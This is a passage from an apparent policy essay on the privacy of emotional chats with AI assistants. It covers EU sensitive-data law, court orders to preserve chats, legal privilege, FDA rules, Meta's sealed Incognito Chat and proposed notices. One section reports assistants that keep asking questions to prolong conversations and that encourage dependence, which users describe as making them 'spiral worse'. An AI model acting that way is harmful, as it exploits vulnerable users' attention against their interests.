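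| "I got off the train because I thought I was dying" | Probably |
| "My doctor has put me on antidepressants" | Yes |

The EU's highest court has tended to read the sensitive categories of data broadly. In 2022 it held that they include information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, such as a partner's name that suggests someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when the medicine needs no prescription. Under this approach, Joan wouldn't have to name a disorder for her account of the train to count as sensitive data.

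A third ruling, in a 2023 case about Meta, may matter even more for general assistants. The court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive. Joan's chat combines an email, an employer's name and a panic attack in one record. No court seems to have decided whether the ruling applies to chats. If it does, the company would need an exception for the whole record.

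A company could comply by asking every user for explicit consent at sign-up, before most of them have anything to confide. It could also ask when a conversation turns to health, but it would have to analyse the conversation to know when to ask. A strict reading of the law would be awkward for every general assistant in Europe, which may be one reason regulators haven't insisted on it.

### What happened to Italy's fine

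Italy's privacy regulator came closest to testing OpenAI's practices. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and hadn't properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to report a data breach, and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

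A court in Rome suspended the Italian data protection authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Irish authorities had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the case belonged to Ireland's regulator. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) misleadingly describes the annulment as overturning the decision's substance.

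The law firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations. The case wouldn't have settled whether chats about sadness are health data even if the Italian regulator had won, because the regulator didn't accuse OpenAI of breaching Article 9. Psychiatric Times took the fine to mean that people can't truly consent to data sharing they can't understand. That principle is sensible, but no court has upheld it in this case.

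### Chats as evidence

Privacy laws generally don't override a court's demand for evidence. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order also covered chats from people with no connection to the case, many of whom had deliberately deleted them.

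OpenAI challenged the order and lost, but the two sides later agreed to end it. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats, though it had to retain those it had already saved for the case. Psychiatric Times still described the order as in force that December. If professionals writing about chatbot privacy can miss such a change, ordinary users have little chance of knowing whether their deleted chats are currently being kept. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

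Most people have more reason to worry about their own lawsuits. If Joan sued her employer for causing her panic attacks, its lawyers could demand the relevant chats directly from her, without involving OpenAI, to look for other causes of her distress. Six weeks of candid messages might well reveal some. If she deleted the chats once she expected a lawsuit, the court could penalize her.

She would struggle to claim privilege. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled on the case of a defendant who had used Claude to think through his legal defence, and the ruling rested partly on Anthropic's privacy policy. The policy allowed the company to use chats for training and to disclose them to others, including the authorities, so the judge found that the user couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. Users may therefore lose a legal protection because of a policy that hardly anyone reads and that may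 not have informed them.

Governments face somewhat higher barriers. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy for police and other officials, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats, but a subpoena can be enough for other account information. For European users, who deal with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, the Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive. It can also disclose data without a warrant in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

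This promise doesn't cover reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. A user could therefore be warned before a detective with a warrant reads her chat, but not before OpenAI's staff choose to send it to that detective.

### Sam Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In the summer of 2025, Altman said that conversations with an AI should have the "same concept of privacy" as those with a therapist, but they do not yet have the legal privilege that therapy has. According to Psychiatric Times, he confirmed that OpenAI would have to produce users' conversations if subpoenaed.

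The best argument for it is that people who can't afford a therapist also have the fear of exposure that worried the Supreme Court in *Jaffee*, but currently have no comparable protection. It also seems unfair for the law to protect a wealthy litigant's therapy sessions while letting an opponent's lawyers read a poorer litigant's chats.

But therapist privilege comes with a duty to keep patients' secrets. An AI privilege alone would keep Joan's chat out of court but leave OpenAI free to read it, train on it and report it. It would also benefit OpenAI, which could refuse demands like the New York Times'. Altman may be sincere, but lawmakers could reasonably ask OpenAI to accept limits on its own access in return.

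Deciding which chats to protect would also be hard. A privilege that covered everything would hide evidence of fraud and planned violence. If it covered only emotional conversations, a judge would have to decide afterwards whether a chat about a hated manager was therapy or office gossip. Users would face the same uncertainty that the Supreme Court wanted to spare therapy clients.

### Medical devices and wellness products

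The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The FDA judges this intent largely from the maker's claims. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a device, but an app sold to help people relax or manage stress generally isn't, because Congress in 2016 excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. The FDA calls such products "general wellness" products and revised its guidance on them in January 2026.

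A general assistant usually falls outside medical-device rules because its maker sells it for general use and doesn't claim that it treats anything. OpenAI states that even its feature for connecting medical records is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". City AM's *Big Tech wants to access your health records* describes ChatGPT Health as a consumer product, not a regulated medical device. The FDA can consider evidence of a company's intent beyond its disclaimers, but widespread use of ChatGPT to cope with anxiety is unlikely to be enough alone to make it a medical device.

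In November 2025 the FDA asked its digital-health advisers how it should assess mental-health devices built on generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. It had cleared Rejoyn, an app for depression, in 2024, but Rejoyn guides patients through fixed exercises and doesn't generate its own replies. One example the advisers discussed was a hypothetical AI therapist that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, which is very different from a general assistant that someone opens to rewrite an email.

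If the FDA did treat ChatGPT as a device, OpenAI would probably have to provide evidence that it works and explain its risks and proper uses. Joan would learn more about what the system can't do, but nothing about who might read her messages. The present rule also gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague. A company that tests its chatbot on people with panic disorder and advertises the results has to satisfy the FDA. OpenAI doesn't, even though more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

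## Proposals for better consent, and the case against relying on it

No law reliably requires OpenAI to ask Joan for anything after the day of the email. People who want to improve her position disagree about how. They could tell her more, build an assistant that does less with what she tells it, or give the company duties that apply regardless of what she clicked. Or they could leave her alone, because an adult who is thinking out loud may not need protecting.

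### Notices when the conversation turns personal

Christakis recommends a standard notice in the chat window saying that people may review some conversations and stating how long the company keeps those it reviews. He also recommends that the company tell users, where feasible, when it sends a chat to a reviewer. A fuller version would also show a prompt when a conversation becomes personal and state plainly what triggers human review. Joan would then learn the main facts while she could still act on them.

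The legal scholar Ryan Calo defended this kind of approach in 2012, arguing that critics had given up on notice too early because they mostly had long texts in mind. Designers can also inform people through sights and sounds, such as a phone camera's shutter sound. A chat window that looked different whenever staff could read the conversation would work similarly.

The usual objection is that people ignore notices. Scientific American reports that users become attached to companion chatbots despite regular pop-ups reminding them that the AI isn't human. But those pop-ups repeat something users already know, and the British labelling experiment suggests that new information has more effect. A prompt about human review would be news to many people at first, but probably not after they had seen it many times.

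A privacy prompt could also feel like a rejection. Some users have felt betrayed when an assistant refused to help them, and a prompt straight after a user writes "I don't want to be here any more" could look like a company protecting itself. No study seems to have tested this. Showing the prompt earlier would be a sensible precaution. Joan could have read it calmly in her third week, when she was dreading a meeting.

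A harder problem is that software has to read a conversation to detect that it has become personal. *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, a critical essay about Trusted Contact, objects that OpenAI's software scans everything a user types to find the dangerous parts. A prompt for personal conversations would require scanning for loneliness and grief as well as suicidal thoughts.

On ChatGPT this would add less monitoring than it seems to, since OpenAI already scans chats for danger. The detection could also run on the user's device. The privacy panel that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested ran its detector in the student's browser, so it flagged a message before any of it reached the chatbot. But distress is much harder to recognise than a name or a phone number. The company would also have to promise not to record when the prompt appeared, because those records would amount to a list of users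 with personal troubles.

Christakis objects to warnings for a different reason. He argues that an assistant's fluent, personal replies encourage people to confide, so warning them against it shifts responsibility from the company to them. He would rather change what the company can do with the chat.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a separate, clearly labelled part of the assistant, perhaps called "Health & Wellbeing — Sealed Mode". Current privacy settings rest mostly on a company's promises, but Sealed Mode would add technical barriers that make it difficult for the company to break them.

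There seems to be some demand for this. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45 percent thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

He cites Apple and Meta as evidence that companies could build it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles AI requests on servers that keep nothing afterwards and that Apple's staff can't look into. Meta's Private Processing, launched in 2025, did something similar for WhatsApp users who asked AI to summarise messages or help with writing.

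In May 2026, two months after Christakis published his proposal, Meta extended its system to whole conversations with its assistant. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that nobody, including Meta, can read an "Incognito Chat". Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, compared it with Sealed Mode:

| Component | Sealed Mode as proposed | Meta's Incognito Chat |
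|---|---|---|
| Training | None, apart from narrow safety exceptions | None, since Meta can't read or keep the chat |
| Advertising | No ads, and no use of the chat to choose ads elsewhere | Not addressed in Meta's technical documents, but Meta has no readable text to use |
| Memory | A separate health profile that the user authorises and can view or delete | None; the assistant forgets the chat when the user leaves it |
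| Retention | Strict limits, with a short window for security logs | The server wipes the data after each request |
| Human review | No random sampling; exceptional access under set criteria, which others can audit | Only if the user reports a message |
| Cryptographic protection | Separate encrypted storage, and processing hidden from staff where feasible | Encryption all the way to a sealed-off part of the server |

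The sealed-off part is a "trusted execution environment", a zone that the chip isolates from the rest of the server. If Joan sent a message in Incognito Chat, it would travel like this:

1. Her phone contacts an outside company, which passes the request to Meta without revealing who she is.
2. The server's hardware sends her phone a cryptographic certificate of the code it is running. If this doesn't match the version that Meta has published, the phone refuses to send anything.
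3. The phone encrypts her message with a temporary key that only the sealed zone shares.
4. Inside the zone, the software decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the software encrypts the reply and sends it back.
5. The zone erases the message from its memory.

Two security firms have examined Meta's system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, and Meta fixed the eight severe ones before launch. NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the message-summarising service stored nothing, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta not colluding with the outside company. These audits are good evidence that the protection is real, but researchers have found ways into such secure zones before. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a person's own phone, which avoids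 the problem but limits how powerful the model can be.

Incognito Chat also doesn't show that all of Sealed Mode is feasible. Christakis wants an assistant that can remember someone's medication without letting the company see it. Meta avoided that problem by having its assistant forget everything in Incognito Chat, so Joan would have to tell it about her manager again every evening.

The closest feature OpenAI has recently added is a PIN lock for individual ChatGPT chats, available since October 2026. It protects users from other people more than from OpenAI. The lock would stop Joan's sister from reading about the panic attacks on Joan's laptop. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that it hides the chat from the user's history and search, but does not change how OpenAI stores the chat or whether OpenAI trains on it.

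### Safety interventions in a chat that nobody can read

The milder interventions would still be possible, because the model reads the message even if no person can. It could show a helpline number or ask Joan what she meant. Good Morning America reports that Incognito Chat has safety features that stop the assistant from answering questions on harmful topics.

Sealing chats would end human review and everything that depends on it. In principle, the sealed zone could still alert a trusted contact automatically without revealing the text, but many alerts could be false alarms, and no reviewer would catch them. Unreviewed police reports would be worse. If the user in Tumbler Ridge had typed the same messages into a sealed chat, nobody at the company could have read or reported them.

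Neither the user nor Meta can recover messages from WhatsApp's incognito AI chats. Adom Online's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot* raises the concern that nobody could therefore establish whether a chat had contributed to a death. That would make it much harder for families to bring lawsuits like those other families have brought against OpenAI and Google.

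Companies might welcome being unable to read users' chats. Christakis and Swire sum up the legal consequence as "no knowledge, no liability", which gives a company a selfish reason to seal chats as well as a good one. But Meta has also made a real sacrifice, since, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, it has limited what it can earn from the chats and what it could hand over later.

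Sealed Mode, as Christakis first described it, would answer only questions about health and wellbeing, to discourage people from using it to hide crimes. Automated checks would look for imminent self-harm and some kinds of abuse, and a serious enough result could still bring in a human under documented rules. That would keep some of the safety benefits but make the word "sealed" slightly misleading. Users would need to know when a human could be brought in, so Sealed Mode would reduce the need for a good notice but not remove it.

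The compromise seems better for someone like Joan than either extreme. Routine training and sampling don't make her safer, and a company could stop both and still keep emergency review.

### Duties that hold whatever the user clicked

Solove doubted that privacy consent works, partly because even a person who read and understood every policy couldn't manage her relations with the hundreds of organisations that hold data about her, or foresee what someone might learn by combining the data. But he was also wary of having the law decide for people, because it would take away choices some of them want to make.

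In 2024 Solove proposed "murky consent", under which the law would keep accepting a click as consent but give it much less force. The click would allow only limited uses of the data, and the company would still have to be loyal to people, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks.

This also answers most of Chomanski and Lauwaert's defence of accepting terms without reading them. People could still skip the terms, as they have a right to, and would lose less by doing so. It fits Joan's case well, since she could reasonably expect help with an email but had no reason to expect staff to read about her panic attacks.

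The duty of loyalty comes from an older proposal by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. He argued that companies that collect sensitive information from people who depend on them should count as "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must put a client's interests ahead of their own when they act for her. Balkin would give online companies narrower duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. An assistant's provider could use Joan's messages to answer her, but not to manipulate her into buying things. General-purpose chatbots currently have no fiduciary or professional responsibility to put users' well-being above their business model, as the privacy researcher Jennifer King told Congress in 2025.

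Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's theory in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, so a company that makes money by holding people's attention can't also be loyal to its users. They added that the label might win companies unearned trust and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up. Balkin replied that a legal duty to users would take priority over the duty to shareholders, just as directors have to obey other laws that reduce profits.

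Balkin's reply seems right about the law, but loyalty is a vague standard in a crisis. If Joan might be suicidal, a loyal company could alert her sister or tell no one, and Joan is the best person to say which. A duty of loyalty would stop the company from exploiting her, but the company would still need to ask her beforehand about choices like this.

### Legal privilege

A privilege for AI chats would bind courts instead of the company. Robbins makes the fullest case against one in *Against an AI Privilege*. He argues that recognised privileges share four features, none of which AI chats have: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty on the listener to keep the secret, a conversation held for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. In his view, an AI that does some of a therapist's work doesn't create a privileged relationship, just as a calculator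 doesn't create one by doing some of an accountant's work. If AI chats were privileged, people could also pass embarrassing documents through a chatbot to hide them from a court. A diary has no privilege, so Joan's chat would get more protection than the same words in a notebook.

Robbins would protect sensitive chats in other ways. Legislatures could limit how long companies keep the chats, bar companies from training on them unless users opt in, and allow emergency disclosure only through a narrow process that a judge supervises. If a chat came up in a lawsuit, the judge could restrict who saw it or black out parts of it.

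Most of this would help Joan more than a privilege would, because it limits the company every day, not only in court. But leaving the rest to judges brings back the uncertainty that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in *Jaffee*. Supervision by a judge could also be too slow if someone is in immediate danger.

Privilege for AI chats might be easier to defend if companies first gave up their own access to them. Christakis thinks a company can't credibly ask courts to stay out of chats that it freely reviews and reuses. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, argues that a company strengthens the case for legal protection by voluntarily restricting itself.

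### Accountability for the design

Vecchione and colleagues think laws should cover the features that draw people in. Their participants complained that the assistant kept asking questions to prolong the chat. One participant told it to stop, got another reply, and remarked, "it still has the last word, right?" Some sessions in the diary study lasted four hours.

The proposals would let users set their own stopping points, have the assistant adopt a calmer style when a conversation grows long or repetitive, and give people in serious distress who rely heavily on the assistant a route to human help. Companies would treat flattery and the encouragement of dependence as safety failures. They would also report incidents and their detection software's error rates to state attorneys general. Users who never read a notice would still be protected, and outsiders could check some of the measures.

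Other measures could hurt the people they are meant to help. Vecchione and colleagues also want limits on "prolonged emotional looping", but a grieving person may need to say the same thing many times, and a company would decide when she had said it often enough. Their study of 18 volunteers can't establish which limits help. It would be safer to start with features that carry out the user's wishes, such as ending a conversation when she asks.

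### The case for leaving people alone

Joan hasn't asked for treatment, and adults are free to brood, complain and reach bad conclusions about their managers without being supervised. The digital-rights group EFF compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and warns that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to express themselves and seek help.

Restraint in regulating these conversations matters most for people with nobody else to confide in. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that having somewhere to let things out "felt a lot less lonely". A ban on emotional conversations would take that away without providing a therapist, and frequent warnings might spoil it. The people who lose out would be hard to count because nobody records the conversations that didn't happen, while a chatbot that harms someone may end up in the news. Legislators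 who hear only about the harms from chatbots will tend to restrict them too much.

The best reply is that the product is designed to keep Joan talking. Another of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said its constant questions "really made me spiral worse". An adult's right to choose also doesn't entitle the company to hide what she is choosing. This reply justifies giving Joan facts and limiting what the company does, but it doesn't justify interrupting her every half hour. People who want regulators to leave her alone should also want the company to leave her alone, by doing less routine review of her conversations and less training on them.

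### A sample notice

The following example notice is for an imaginary assistant that serves adults and has rules similar to ChatGPT's. It would appear once, when a conversation first became personal.

> You can keep typing. Here is what happens to this chat. We store it, and we train our AI on it unless you turn that off. Our staff may read it. A court can make us hand it over. Software checks messages for signs of danger. If you mention suicide, you'll see a helpline. We don't call the police about suicide, and we alert a friend only if you've chosen one. We may call the police if our staff think you're about to seriously hurt someone else. This is an AI, not a therapist. It can misjudge how you're doing, and nobody will check on you later. Buttons: [Turn off training] [Continue in a temporary chat] [Choose a contact]

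Many people would still dismiss it, but they would be more likely to read it than a privacy policy because it is short, several of its facts would be new to most users, and the buttons give them something to do. It leaves out what others could infer from a chat, such as a diagnosis the user never mentioned. Another sentence could cover that, but each addition makes people less likely to read the rest.

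The first sentence is meant to keep the notice from feeling like a rejection. Joan might still find the notice unsettling, because she can infer from it that software has been assessing her messages. A permanent link labeled "Who can see this?" would avoid both the surprise and the extra monitoring, but fewer people would open it. A company could show everyone the link and add the notice only where detection runs on the user's own device.

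Some people would say less after reading the notice, as therapy clients do when the limits of confidentiality are wide. But someone who wants to talk about suicide and fears a police visit might say more after reading the paragraph on danger. That paragraph could also help a violent person hide a plan, though it would reveal little that hasn't already been in the news. The company would have to keep the notice accurate, and if it loosened its criteria for calling the police, it would have to show users a new version before applying the new criteria.

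The notice for a sealed chat would omit most of the sentences about storage, training and staff, but it would need to include an explanation of any remaining exceptions and a warning that nobody could send help.

A company might argue that Joan agreed to training on her chats by continuing to type after she saw the notice. The law should therefore require separate consent for training, as California's vetoed therapy bill would have done for AI recordings of therapy. The notice would help Joan understand her position better, but her employer's lawyers could also cite it in court to show that she had been warned. Judge Rakoff counted a privacy policy against a Claude user, and a plain warning in the chat itself would be stronger evidence.
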